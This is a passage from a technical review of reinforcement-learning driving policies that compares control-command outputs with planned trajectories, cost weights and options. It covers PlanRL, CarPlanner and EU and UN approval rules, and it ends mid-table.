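A policy that runs ten times a second would output the same ten steering values in all three cases during the first second. Each value applies for a tenth of a second and moves the car less than a centimetre sideways in that time. A person watching the values could not tell which manoeuvre the car was making until it was well under way.

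With a map, the person could do better. On a straight road the car cannot be following a bend, and if there is no lane on the left, it is probably not changing lanes. But the person is then inferring the car's intention from the road, as any driver behind could. That inference fails when the car does something that makes no sense, and those are the cases a safety assessor most wants to catch.

The most serious objection to premise 3 is that, although a single command reveals little, a computer could recover the car's path by running the policy forward in a simulator. It would start from the present scene, use the policy to compute a command, move the simulated car and the other road users forward by a tenth of a second, and feed the new scene back into the policy. Thirty repetitions would produce a three-second path that anyone could draw on a map. For a network as small as Roach, running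 the policy thirty times would itself take very little computing.

This method, often called a rollout, needs several things besides the policy:

- a model of how the car responds to commands, which a manufacturer can measure on the real vehicle
- a forecast of what the other road users will do, including how they will react to the car
- a way to produce the policy's next input, which is easy for a bird's-eye drawing but much harder for camera images from places the car has not yet reached
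- a copy of any memory that the network carries from one step to the next
- a rule for handling chance, if the policy draws its actions at random.

The forecast is the weakest part of the rollout. If the rollout assumes that a cyclist will ride straight on, it may show the car passing at a steady speed. If the cyclist then pulls out, the policy will receive a different input and may brake or swerve, even though the rollout correctly showed what the policy would have done if the cyclist had ridden straight on.

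A planned trajectory has some of the same weakness. Planners usually compute a new trajectory several times a second, so the car may abandon the one on the screen as soon as the cyclist moves. But a trajectory is more directly connected to the car's movement than a rollout is, because the tracking controller is designed to follow it. A rollout is only a prediction, and if its model of traffic is poor, the real car may depart from the predicted path even though the policy works as intended. However, an engineer can repeat a rollout with the cyclist pulling out, stopping or falling over to see how the policy would respond each time, which a single trajectory doesn't show.

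Premise 3 is therefore true of commands read one at a time, but a rollout in a good enough simulator can recover much of the car's intended path. Neither a rollout nor a planned trajectory explains why the policy chose that path. If approval required such an explanation, an unreadable network that outputs trajectories would face the same difficulty as one that outputs steering values.

### Whether any rule demands an interpretable policy

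The EU regulation does not require an interpretable policy. Its original 2022 text, which the Commission has since amended, covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, and in automated parking. The performance requirements concern what the vehicle does and apply to the automated driving system, which is the hardware and software that drive the car. A policy is one component of that system, and no requirement specifies whether it must output a trajectory, a manoeuvre or a steering angle.

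The documentation requirements come closer. A manufacturer must list every input to the system and describe how each affects the system's behaviour. It must outline how the system makes decisions, and its hazard analysis must cover the decision-making process. The authority then uses spot checks to establish that the argument for safety is "understandable and logical".

These requirements are harder to meet the more detail the authority wants. Roach's bird's-eye image contains more than half a million values, and nobody could usefully describe the effect of each. A manufacturer could instead describe the effects of larger things, such as vehicles ahead and red lights, and support the description with experiments. The text does not specify how much detail is enough. The demand for an understandable argument also applies to the manufacturer's reasoning about safety, which can be clear even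 if the network is not. For example, a manufacturer could say, "We do not know how the network recognises a cyclist, but it stopped for one in all of these tests, and here is why the tests cover our route." This argument is understandable, but an authority might still reject it as too weak.

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) analyses Europe's approach to unreadable systems. Eriksson argues that established vehicle regulation cannot certify automated driving systems in the usual way, because nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory how they will behave on real roads. The difficulty comes partly from the software and partly from its encounters with an open environment. A readable decision rule would remove only the first part, because a person could know every rule the car follows and still not foresee what happens when it meets a confused cyclist and an impatient bus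 driver.

Eriksson identifies three ways the EU regulation deals with this. It limits where and when the cars may drive. It uses scenario tests to evaluate how the whole system behaves instead of how its components work. And it moves part of the assessment onto public roads, through road tests and surveillance after the cars are on sale. Eriksson sees the result as a continuing experiment on the public, in which approval never resolves the uncertainty.

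This supports the view that an unreadable policy can be approved in the EU, although manufacturers must document some of how the system decides. Supporters of the argument could also use it to say that the EU requires too little. An authority that understood the mechanism better might settle more questions before the public encountered the car. But Eriksson's complaint would apply just as much to an unreadable network that output a trajectory.

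The two UN regulations do not appear to require an interpretable policy either. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists the headings of the draft global regulation as driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring after deployment. None of these headings concerns the form of the policy. In October 2026, after the forum had adopted the rules, Japan proposed that regulators consider whether end-to-end systems need requirements of their own, which suggests that the current rules contain no such requirements.

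Japan's concerns closely resemble premise 2. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan said it is hard to see how end-to-end systems make decisions, to reproduce their behaviour, and to find root causes after accidents. It also acknowledged advantages, such as flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on expensive detailed maps. But Japan defined these systems as those that use a single AI model from perception to decision-making. Such a model can output a trajectory as easily as a steering angle, so new requirements might affect systems with either output.

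The same month, the Netherlands proposed instead to regulate AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's organisation, by auditing its processes for data, model development, testing and changes. This would avoid AI tests for particular products and leave the choice of policy to the manufacturer. An authority could learn a lot about the company's training process and still know rather little about how the network decides.

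The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking government approval before sale. NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance in July 2026. The new version may include a chapter on the safety case, and the public can comment until July 2027.

Manufacturers and assessors also use voluntary technical standards. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, without prescribing any particular technology. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. EU assessors must be competent in an earlier version of that standard. ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on the safety of AI components in road vehicles.

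The argument therefore overstates what current law requires. A manufacturer that relies on direct control must find another way to operate the indicators, record lane changes and explain crashes. It can do some of this with additional outputs, rollouts and good recordings, and no rule requires it to replace the policy. The rules could change, since end-to-end AI is on the work list for the second phase of the UN regulations. The group in charge first meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments, which must remain performance-based and technology-neutral.

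## Planned trajectories in place of control commands

If a policy outputs a planned path, nobody has to reconstruct the path from steering values. Lim and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST recently developed PlanRL with Hyundai in an attempt to train such a policy without losing driving performance. PlanRL keeps Roach's network, reward and training method almost unchanged, but replaces the two control commands with two numbers that determine a trajectory. Comparing the two policies therefore gives some idea of how much driving performance is lost by making the output readable.

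Lim and colleagues criticize policies that output control commands for three reasons. The commands do not show the car's planned path, which makes its decisions hard to check. The network has to learn the right steering for every kind of bend, without built-in information about the road's shape. These policies are also poorly suited to teaching the end-to-end systems that lead current benchmarks built on real driving data, because those systems output trajectories.

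A student can learn from a recording of the path Roach drives in a simulator, so the complaint about teaching is only partly right. The difficulty comes when the student is driving and the expert has to show what it would do from the student's current position. Roach can supply a steering value immediately but a trajectory only after a rollout, whereas PlanRL computes a trajectory at every step. Lim and colleagues leave training a student with PlanRL as the expert to future work.

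### From two numbers to a path

PlanRL's network receives the same kind of bird's-eye picture as Roach. It outputs an acceleration along the road, between −3.2 and 3.5 m/s², and a target offset, which is how far the car should be to the left or right of its route, up to 3.5 metres. A conventional program, the planner, turns these two numbers into a trajectory for the next second.

The planner works in Frenet coordinates, which follow the road. The coordinate *s* is the distance along the route, and *d* is the distance to the side of it. A car that is 40 metres along the route and half a metre to its left has *s* = 40 and *d* = 0.5, whether the road there is straight or curved. *A Trajectory Generator for High-Density Traffic and Diverse Agent-Interaction Scenarios* (2025) gives the formula for converting these coordinates back to a position *p* on the map:

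$$p = r(s) + d\, n(s)$$

Here *r*(*s*) is the point on the route at distance *s*, and *n*(*s*) is an arrow of length one that points sideways from the route at that point.

With these coordinates, the network no longer has to learn how to steer round each bend. Roach has to output a steering value that suits the curve, whereas PlanRL can output an offset of zero to stay on the route on any road. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Model Predictive Control for Preventing Overtakes in Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses Frenet coordinates for a similar reason. It describes learning in fixed map coordinates as inefficient because the results depend on the car's absolute position, the shape of the track and the starting point. Roach doesn't have quite that problem, because its picture moves and turns with the car.

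The offset is also easier to read than a steering value. As in the earlier example, a car following a bend, changing lane or swerving around a fallen branch can produce the same steering values for a second. In PlanRL the target offset would be about 0 for the bend, 3.5 metres for the lane change and 1.7 metres for the swerve. However, PlanRL measures the offset from the route, so the offset stays near zero if the route changes lane. Most of PlanRL's lane changes probably follow the route in this way, because CARLA's routes specify a lane and the reward penalises straying from it. A person has to see the trajectory on a map to recognise such a lane change.

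Training a policy to plan trajectories is an older idea than PlanRL. In *An End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, Moghadam, Alizadeh and colleagues (2020) trained a policy on simulated motorways in CARLA to produce trajectories for a controller to follow. Both the policy's inputs and its trajectories were in Frenet coordinates. Lim and colleagues claim only to be the first to use this approach for expert policies on the CARLA benchmark.

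For motion along the road, PlanRL's planner keeps the acceleration *a* constant:

$$s(t) = s_0 + v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2$$

A car travelling at 5 m/s and given an acceleration of −2 m/s² covers 4 metres in the next second and slows to 3 m/s.

Sideways motion needs a smoother curve, because the car should end up parallel to the route and not drift past its target. The planner uses a quintic polynomial, which adds up the powers of the time *t* from zero to five, each multiplied by its own coefficient *c*:

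$$d(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} c_k\, t^k$$

The sideways position, speed and acceleration at the start and at the end give six conditions, which determine the six coefficients. The starting values describe the car's current motion. The planner normally sets the final position to the target offset and the final sideways speed and acceleration to zero.

Before computing the curve, the program checks whether the car can move that far in the time available. It calculates the greatest possible sideways movement as

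$$\Delta d_{\max} = \dot d_0\, T + \tfrac{1}{2}\, a_{\max} T^2$$

where the first term is the car's present sideways speed multiplied by the time *T*, which is 1 second, and *a*<sub>max</sub> is 3 m/s² towards the target. Lim and colleagues call this the kinematic feasibility check. If the target is too far away, the planner replaces it with the furthest point the formula allows. It also changes the conditions at the end of the curve, so that the car is still moving and accelerating sideways when the second is over. A PID controller then turns the finished trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

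### Checking the equations by hand

Suppose the car is following its route with no sideways motion, and the network outputs an offset of 3.5 metres. The car can move sideways by at most ½ × 3 × 1² = 1.5 metres, so the planner reduces the target to 1.5 metres. Lim and colleagues write that they chose the 3.5-metre range so that the car could complete a lane change in a single planning cycle, but their check prevents this.

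Now suppose the network asks for 1 metre. This is less than 1.5 metres, so it passes the check, and the planner computes a curve that ends 1 metre to the side with no sideways speed or acceleration:

$$d(t) = 10t^3 - 15t^4 + 6t^5$$

Differentiating twice gives the sideways acceleration:

$$\ddot d(t) = 60t - 180t^2 + 120t^3$$

This sideways acceleration peaks at 5.8 m/s² after about 0.21 seconds, nearly twice the 3 m/s² used in the check. The formula for the greatest movement allows the car to accelerate in one direction for the whole second, but the car has to spend part of that second slowing its sideways motion to settle at its new offset. Even an ideal movement, with 3 m/s² in one direction for half a second and then 3 m/s² in the other, would move the car only 0.75 metres.

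The same calculation for other offsets gives a stranger result.

| Offset the network asks for | Offset after 1 second | Sideways speed after 1 second | Peak sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0 | 2.9 m/s² |
| 1 m | 1 m | 0 | 5.8 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 0 | 8.7 m/s² |
| 3.5 m | 1.5 m | 3 m/s | 4.1 m/s² |

A request for 1.5 metres produces a much harsher path than a request for 3.5 metres. The smaller request narrowly passes the check, so the planner tries to make the car reach its target and stop moving sideways within the second. That takes an acceleration of 8.7 m/s², which is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. The larger request fails the check, so the planner lets the car keep moving sideways, but the acceleration still exceeds 3 m/s².

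The check also ignores forward speed. If the car is standing still and the network outputs zero acceleration and an offset of 1 metre, the equations produce a path in which the car slides 1 metre sideways without moving forward. At 4 m/s, the same offset would require a turn with a radius of about 3 metres, and most cars need at least 5. *A Trajectory Generator for High-Density Traffic and Diverse Agent-Interaction Scenarios* avoids this by testing the curvature κ of the path itself against the vehicle's smallest turning radius *R*<sub>min</sub>:

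$$\kappa(t) = \frac{|\dot x \ddot y - \dot y \ddot x|}{(\dot x^2 + \dot y^2)^{3/2}} \le \frac{1}{R_{\min}}$$

It limits the sideways acceleration as well. PlanRL could adopt both limits without any change to its network.

The simulated car's actual acceleration may differ from these calculations. The simulator runs at ten steps a second, and PlanRL apparently computes a new trajectory at every step, so the car may follow only the first tenth of a second of each one. The PID controller may also smooth out the harshest parts. But in the 1-metre example, the planned acceleration passes 3 m/s² within that first tenth of a second, so frequent replanning would not necessarily keep the car within the limit.

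Anyone with the equations and a calculator can find these faults, and an engineer could repair them in a few lines of code. A similar fault in Roach would be somewhere among its 1.5 million parameters, and people would probably discover it only by watching the car drive. This is an advantage of dividing the work between a network and a conventional planner, but only the planner becomes easier to inspect. The equations show what happens when the network outputs an offset of 1.5 metres, but not how often it does so or in what traffic.

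### Results against Roach

Lim and colleagues compared PlanRL with their own reproduction of Roach. They trained each policy for up to ten million steps in six CARLA towns and tested it in the same towns. One test used 76 routes across all six towns. The other, NoCrash, used 25 routes in each of two towns, with heavy traffic and many pedestrians. They also tested a version of PlanRL without the feasibility check.

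The success rate in the table is the share of routes the car completed without a collision or another infraction that ends the drive. All figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Test | Policy | Success rate (%) | Driving score (%) | Vehicle collisions per km | Red lights run per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 routes | Roach | 59 | 75 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| | PlanRL without the check | 61 | 79 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
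| | PlanRL | 67 | 80 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| NoCrash, Town 1 | Roach | 73 | 84 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| | PlanRL without the check | 85 | 93 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| | PlanRL | 92 | 95 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| NoCrash, Town 2 | Roach | 65 | 80 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| | PlanRL without the check | 76 | 87 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| | PlanRL | 80 | 88 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

PlanRL has a higher success rate and driving score than Roach in all three tests. Its abstract reports gains on NoCrash of 11 points in driving score and 19 in success rate, but these are for Town 1, and the gains in Town 2 are 8 and 15 points. On the 76 routes, the two policies hit other vehicles equally often, so PlanRL's higher scores there come from other improvements. It completed 99% of the average route, against 96% for Roach, and got stuck less often. Adding a hand-written emergency-brake rule to Roach improved its success rate on these routes about as much as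 PlanRL's design did.

Some of PlanRL's advantage over Roach may come from its input rather than from planning trajectories. Lim and colleagues draw the route in the input image as a thin line, where Roach uses a broad band. They write that the line works better in experiments, but they do not report Roach's scores with it, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributes.

The feasibility check raises the success rate by 4 to 7 points but the driving score by only 1 or 2, which is within the variation between seeds. Despite its obvious gaps, the check may help because it removes the most extreme paths. Without it, a request for 3.5 metres would produce a curve with a peak sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity and far beyond what any ordinary car can do.

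Planning adds little delay. Roach takes 4.9 milliseconds per decision and PlanRL takes 6.6, including 1.1 for the planner and 0.6 for the controller. Both totals are small compared with the 100 milliseconds between decisions.

These results are good evidence that a policy can output trajectories and still drive at least as well as Roach in CARLA. This matters for the argument about safety approval because a developer might otherwise argue that better driving requires control commands.

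### What PlanRL's trajectories reveal

The evidence that PlanRL is more interpretable is much weaker. Lim and colleagues show a scene in which an oncoming vehicle forces both policies to swerve. PlanRL returns to its route, while Roach gets stuck. A green line shows the PlanRL car's planned trajectory, and they describe this line as "significantly improving the interpretability of the algorithm", but they did not ask anyone to read the trajectories. A simple test would be to stop the simulation at random moments, show people the scene with or without the line, and ask what the car will do next.

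People might not do much better with the line, because it covers only one second. PlanRL's reward does not favour speeds above 6 m/s (about 22 km/h), so the line is at most about 6 metres long, little longer than the car. A safety driver needs several seconds to take over, so the line would give a person in the car almost no warning, though it could help an engineer who replays a recording slowly.

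The planned trajectory is also less informative about speed than about steering. PlanRL's first output is an acceleration, much like Roach's, and the trajectory only shows where that acceleration would take the car. When Roach slowed at green lights, nobody could tell from its output whether it was slowing for a pedestrian. A PlanRL trajectory that gets shorter as the car approaches a green light would be just as ambiguous. PlanRL could learn the same habit, because its reward calculates the desired speed in the same way as Roach's.

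Lim and colleagues kept Roach's network and changed only its final output layer, so PlanRL's choice of trajectory is as opaque as Roach's choice of steering value. PlanRL has a more readable output than Roach and a readable planner, but its network is not a readable decision rule.

### CarPlanner's eight-second plans

A longer trajectory would be more useful to a reader, but it is harder to learn. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CarPlanner*, trained a policy with PPO that plans eight seconds ahead. It works as follows:

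1. One network predicts where all the other road users will go over the next eight seconds.
2. The program lists possible plans, each of which combines one of up to five routes with one of 12 average speeds. There can therefore be as many as 60.
3. For each plan, the policy outputs the car's position and heading one second ahead. The program moves the imagined scene forward by a second, and the policy outputs the next position. Eight repetitions produce a trajectory.
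4. A second network scores the plans, and a set of rules scores the trajectories for safety, progress and comfort. The program adds the scores with fixed weights and picks the highest. If no trajectory is safe, it orders an emergency stop.

This is a rollout of the kind described earlier, except that a controller then follows the result.

The route and speed stay fixed throughout a trajectory. Zhang, Liang and colleagues also tested a design that produced varied plans by choosing each step partly at random, so a plan could begin as a turn and then drift towards another route. Its closed-loop score on nuPlan was 86.9 out of 100, compared with 94.1 for the version with a fixed route and speed. The score combines progress, safety, comfort and obedience to speed limits.

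CarPlanner scored 94.1 on 261 scenes in which other road users followed their recorded movements. On the same scenes, PDM-Closed, a planner with hand-written rules, scored 90.1, and the best rival policy trained by imitation scored 91.9. A version of CarPlanner trained by imitation scored 93.4, so most of the lead over these rivals did not depend on reinforcement learning. When the other vehicles reacted to the car, CarPlanner scored 91.1 and PDM-Closed 91.6. Zhang, Liang and colleagues attribute this to CarPlanner's training, in which the predicted traffic never reacts. On another 318 scenes with replayed traffic, CarPlanner scored 91.5 and PDM-Closed 91.2. CarPlanner made more progress there but was slightly worse at avoiding collisions.

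The predictions affect how a person should read the plan. CarPlanner's trajectory shows what the car will do if other road users don't respond to it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues also trained a version that predicts their responses, which is more realistic, but its score fell to 91.0. In one scene, that version had learned to predict that pedestrians would give way, so it drove forward and hit them. Eight seconds of clear road on a display could therefore mean either that the road is clear or that the planner predicts people will move out of the way.

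Human driving strongly influences these trajectories. The reward penalises the distance between the planned position and the human driver's recorded position, and deducts a point if the car would collide or leave the road. Without the comparison to the human, the score fell to 31.8, because the car mostly stayed still to avoid those deductions. Training also gives little weight to the more distant parts of the plan. The discount factor is 0.1 and each step lasts a second, so a reward's weight falls to a tenth with each additional second into the future.

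Labels such as "straight on at medium speed" describe the candidate plans in simple terms, but the trajectories do not always match them. Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that 79.6% of the trajectories followed their assigned route and only 43.0% kept to their assigned speed range, compared with 20% and 8.3% for the version with random steps. Those lower figures are what chance would give with five routes and 12 speed ranges. Some mismatches are probably sensible, since a car behind a queue has to slow down even if its plan is labelled as fast. Even so, the trajectory is a better guide than the label to the car's planned movement.

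Zhang, Liang and colleagues designed CarPlanner to output trajectories because policies that output control commands need many short steps, which makes simulation slow and exploration inconsistent. Their method processed about 1,600 training samples a second, compared with 26 for a method that used a conventional simulator. The trajectories are readable, but the team chose them for practical reasons rather than to make driving easier to understand. Other researchers chose direct control for practical reasons too.

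### What is lost in following a plan

Jaeger and colleagues argue instead for direct control. nuPlan's simulated car responds to an acceleration and a rate of steering, so waypoints must be converted into these commands. The standard controller, a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), uses a simplified model of the car to find commands that keep the tracking error small without large control movements. CaRL avoids this conversion by outputting the commands itself.

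To measure how much the conversion lowers driving scores, Jaeger and colleagues had the simulated car follow trajectories recorded from human drivers. They compared the standard LQR, an iterative LQR that is more accurate but needs more computing, and "perfect tracking", which moves the car directly to each recorded position. The table gives nuPlan's closed-loop scores.

| How the car followed the human trajectory | Traffic replays a recording | Traffic reacts to the car |
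|---|---|---|
| Standard LQR | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| Iterative LQR | 96.2 | 82.1 |
| Perfect tracking | 96.4 | 82.0 |

The standard controller lowers the score by nearly 3 points in replayed traffic, although the trajectories are identical. With it, the car leaves the drivable area more often and has more collisions. All three methods score much lower in reactive traffic, presumably because the recorded driver cannot respond when the simulated vehicles behave differently from the real ones.

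This is good evidence against the standard controller but weaker evidence against trajectories, because the iterative LQR recovers almost the whole loss and comes within 0.2 points of perfect tracking. Jaeger and colleagues call its performance great and object mainly to the computation it requires. They conclude that simulators should let researchers choose their own controllers. They did not train CaRL to output trajectories, so their experiment does not show how much performance a learned policy would lose by doing so.

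PlanRL's results seem to suggest the opposite, since it follows its trajectories with a simple PID controller and still scores higher than Roach. One explanation is that PlanRL trained with the controller, so it could learn to compensate for the controller's mistakes. If the controller always cuts corners by 20 centimetres, for example, the policy can earn more reward by planning a path 20 centimetres too wide. A recorded human trajectory cannot adapt, so the full tracking error remains.

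With this kind of compensation, the car would drive correctly, but the path on the screen would be wrong by 20 centimetres at every corner. Nobody has shown that PlanRL compensates in this way. Lim and colleagues say that their feasibility check minimises tracking errors, but they support this with driving scores and do not report how far the car strayed from its planned paths. A developer who offers trajectories as evidence of what a car will do should measure that distance, because safety drivers and checking programs rely on the car following its plan.

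CarPlanner cannot learn such corrections because, during training, the program places the car exactly at the positions the policy outputs. A controller moves the car only during testing. CarPlanner's plans may therefore show more directly where the car should go, but the car may follow them less closely.

### Scoring candidates and setting a planner's priorities

A policy can influence a trajectory without generating it. Li and colleagues list several outputs that lie between a manoeuvre and a control command, including target points and the weights in a conventional planner's cost function.

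One approach is to give the policy a fixed library of trajectories and let it score them. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses a network to give each candidate *i* a score *z*<sub>i</sub> and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9%. These probabilities are more informative than a single trajectory because they also show which alternatives the policy nearly chose. If the policy assigns 51% to passing a cyclist and 49% to waiting behind, an engineer can see that the decision was close. But the scores come from a neural network, so they do not explain why one path scored higher than another.

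A cost function can provide part of that explanation. A conventional planner gives each candidate trajectory separate costs for factors such as lost time, discomfort and closeness to other road users. It multiplies each cost by a weight, adds them up and picks the candidate with the lowest total. For example, it might compare waiting behind a parked van with passing the van close to a pedestrian.

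| | Lost time | Discomfort | Closeness | Total if closeness has weight 3 | Total if closeness has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Pass | 2 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 7 |

The car waits when closeness has a weight of 3 and everything else has a weight of 1, but it passes if the weight on closeness falls to 1. "The car waited because passing would have taken it too close to the pedestrian" therefore faithfully explains the planner's choice, and anyone can verify it by repeating the sum. If a neural network chose the weights, however, this does not explain why it chose them.

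*A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control* (2024) describes a policy whose choice of weights is easy to interpret. The policy controls a car on a racetrack by choosing from a catalogue of 26 sets of weights for a model predictive controller. After training, it chose sets 0 to 10 on long straights, 11 to 14 as the track began to curve, and 15 to 25 in the bends. The designers had optimised the sets for those purposes beforehand, so an unsuitable choice, such as a set for straights in a bend, would be easy to notice. City traffic is much more varied and may not divide into such obvious cases.

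This arrangement can also make it easier to move from a simulator to a real car. *Integration of Reinforcement Learning Based Behavior Planning With Sampling Based Motion Planning* (2023) describes a policy that sets objectives for an established motion planner, which finds a smooth path. The paper also reports tests in a real vehicle on proving grounds. These tests suggest the approach is practical, though proving grounds lack the unpredictable traffic of public roads.

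Weights can be misleading when read as priorities. *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022) describes a planner that learned its weights from human driving. The learned weights led to fewer failures in closed-loop tests than hand-set weights. But training adjusts the weights partly to balance the different scales of the costs. If one cost is usually around 100 and another around 1, a small weight on the first can matter more than a large weight on the second. According to the paper, the learned weights therefore may not reflect how much each consideration matters in human driving.

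*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a language model to set the weights. The model receives a description of the scene, the current weights and any request from the user. It states the intended behaviour, gives each cost a whole-number weight from 0 to 10, sets some further parameters, and explains the changes in everyday language. It is instructed not to mention weights, parameters or costs in that explanation. This might make the explanation easier for a passenger to understand, but only the weights and parameters affect the planner. The explanation could say that the car will leave more room for cyclists even though the weight on closeness hasn't changed. An engineer can detect this by comparing the old and new settings, because the planner's inputs are a short list of named numbers.

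## Manoeuvres and driving skills as the policy's actions

A trajectory shows where a car will go, but a person still has to work out which manoeuvre it belongs to. Some policies instead output the name of a manoeuvre, such as "change lane left", and another program or network then drives the car for the several seconds the manoeuvre takes.

### Options

Much of this work uses the options framework of Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option is a course of action that can last many time steps. It has three parts:

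- an initiation set, which contains the states in which the option may start
- a policy of its own, which chooses the actions while the option runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

The option "change lane left" might start only if the left lane has a large enough gap, steer towards the centre of that lane, and end when the car reaches it. A master policy picks an option, waits for it to end, and picks the next. A single control command also counts as an option, one that always ends after one step.

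Options last for different lengths of time, so the value *Q* of choosing option *o* in state *s* has to take its duration into account:

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_k)\right]$$

Here *k* is the number of steps the option lasts, and *V*(*s*<sub>k</sub>) is the policy's expected return from the state in which the option ends. The factor γ<sup>k</sup> discounts this return more the longer the manoeuvre takes.

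Suppose a car is behind a lorry on a motorway. It earns a reward of 0.6 per step there, 0.5 while changing lane, and 1 in the free lane to the left. With γ = 0.99, staying behind the lorry for good is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60. At ten steps a second, a five-second lane change lasts 50 steps, so its value is

$$0.5 \times \frac{1-0.99^{50}}{1-0.99} + 0.99^{50} \times \frac{1}{1-0.99} \approx 80$$

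The car should therefore overtake. If the lane change took 15 seconds, it would be worth only about 61, barely more than staying put.

### Ten seconds on a motorway

Suppose that, over ten seconds, the car follows the lorry for two seconds, changes lane, and then speeds up. A policy with direct control outputs 100 pairs of steering and acceleration values in that time, while a policy that chooses options makes three decisions.

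| Time | Option | Pairs of control commands | Weight of a reward when the option starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | follow the lorry | 20 | 1.00 |
| 2–7 s | change lane left | 50 | 0.82 |
| 7–10 s | speed up | 30 | 0.49 |

The car receives 100 pairs of commands with or without options, but the master policy doesn't have to learn those commands if it uses options. If the overtaking goes well, training assigns credit to three choices instead of a hundred.

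The choice at two seconds also gives the car a definite moment to switch on the indicator and record the start of the lane change. The termination condition shows whether the car completed or abandoned the lane change.

### Hybrid options on a simulated motorway

De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, wrote a small set of options by hand and trained only the master policy.

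| Option | When it may start | What it does | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | always | brakes as hard as possible and holds its sideways position | after one step |
| Maintain | if continuing is safe | keeps its speed and sideways position | after one step |
| Slow down or speed up | if the new speed is safe | changes speed in increments of 2 m/s | at the new speed, or if that speed becomes unsafe |
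| Change lane left or right | if the move is safe and the speed is at least 3 m/s | steers to the nearest lane centre on that side in about 5 seconds | within 5 cm of the lane centre, below 3 m/s, or if the move becomes unsafe |

"Safe" has a precise meaning here. For any two vehicles, one behind the other, the options enforce a braking criterion:

$$\min\left(\Delta x,\; \Delta x + \frac{v_L^2}{2b} - \frac{v_F^2}{2b}\right) > \Delta x_{\text{safe}}$$

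Δ*x* is the present gap, *v*<sub>L</sub> and *v*<sub>F</sub> are the speeds of the leading and following vehicles, and *b* is the maximum deceleration of either vehicle. The second expression in the brackets is the gap that would remain if both braked to a stop. If *b* is 6 m/s², a car at 30 m/s behind a lorry at 22 m/s needs a gap of about 35 metres plus the safe distance.

To check a manoeuvre, the program assumes that the car moves instantly to its target position and speed while everything else stays the same. It tests the criterion at the target and at points between the current state and the target. This forecast is crude because the other vehicles will move during a five-second lane change, but the program repeats the check at every step and ends the manoeuvre if the check fails.

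De Cooman and Suykens trained four policies:

- The baseline has no options. At every step it outputs a desired change in speed and a desired change in sideways position.
- The single-option policy runs one option at a time, so it cannot speed up while changing lane.
- The combined policy runs one option for speed and another for sideways position, and replaces each when it ends.
- The hybrid policy outputs a desired change in speed at every step but uses options for sideways movement.

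In all four, conventional controllers turn the result into steering and acceleration. The experiment therefore doesn't compare options with raw control commands. The baseline also has to respect the braking criterion.

The simulated motorway had three lanes, with straight and curved stretches. The other vehicles followed fixed rules for keeping their distance and changing lane. The policies received privileged input, namely exact speeds and distances from the simulator. De Cooman and Suykens trained each design ten times from different random starting points and picked the best for further tests.

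During training, the hybrid policy had the highest average reward and the least variation between runs. Its reward and the baseline's levelled off after about 200,000 steps, while the single-option policy learned much more slowly and may not have finished learning. Hybrid training took about 30% more computing time than the baseline.

The policies differed less clearly in the tests in calm and dense traffic. De Cooman and Suykens write in their abstract that the hybrid policy outperformed the baseline, but they describe the test performance of all four policies as "very comparable". All four did better than a cautious rule-based driver. The baseline and the hybrid policy seemed to do best in traffic denser than any in training.

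The options' clearest benefit was comfort. Lane changes took about five seconds with options, whereas the baseline's varied widely in duration and were often too abrupt. The single and combined policies changed speed in noticeable jumps because of the 2 m/s increments. None of the four policies, including the baseline, crashed in training or evaluation, so the absence of crashes is probably due to the braking criterion rather than the options.

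### Learned skills and learned control

Hand-written options limit the car to what their designers thought of, so other researchers have tried to give the policy a wider choice. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Parameterized Skills and Priors*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to choose the parameters of a motion skill instead of control commands. Such a skill is a short stretch of driving whose shape depends on a few numbers. They report faster learning and better driving in dense simulated traffic than with earlier skill-based methods. Some earlier methods learned their skills from recordings of experts. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving Using Task-Agnostic and Ego-Centric Motion Skills*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that such recordings are costly to collect and often unbalanced or suboptimal.

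Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, trained two networks together. Once a second, the upper network chooses a lane (left, right or the current one) and how far ahead in that lane the car should aim. A program draws a smooth curve to that point. Ten times a second, the lower network takes the curve as part of its input and sets the steering and acceleration. A safety mechanism replaces risky choices and can end the upper network's choice before the second is over.

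They tested it on a simulated three-lane motorway against policies with other structures.

| Policy | Average speed (m/s) | Lane changes per drive | Average steering angle (radians) | Collision rate (%) |
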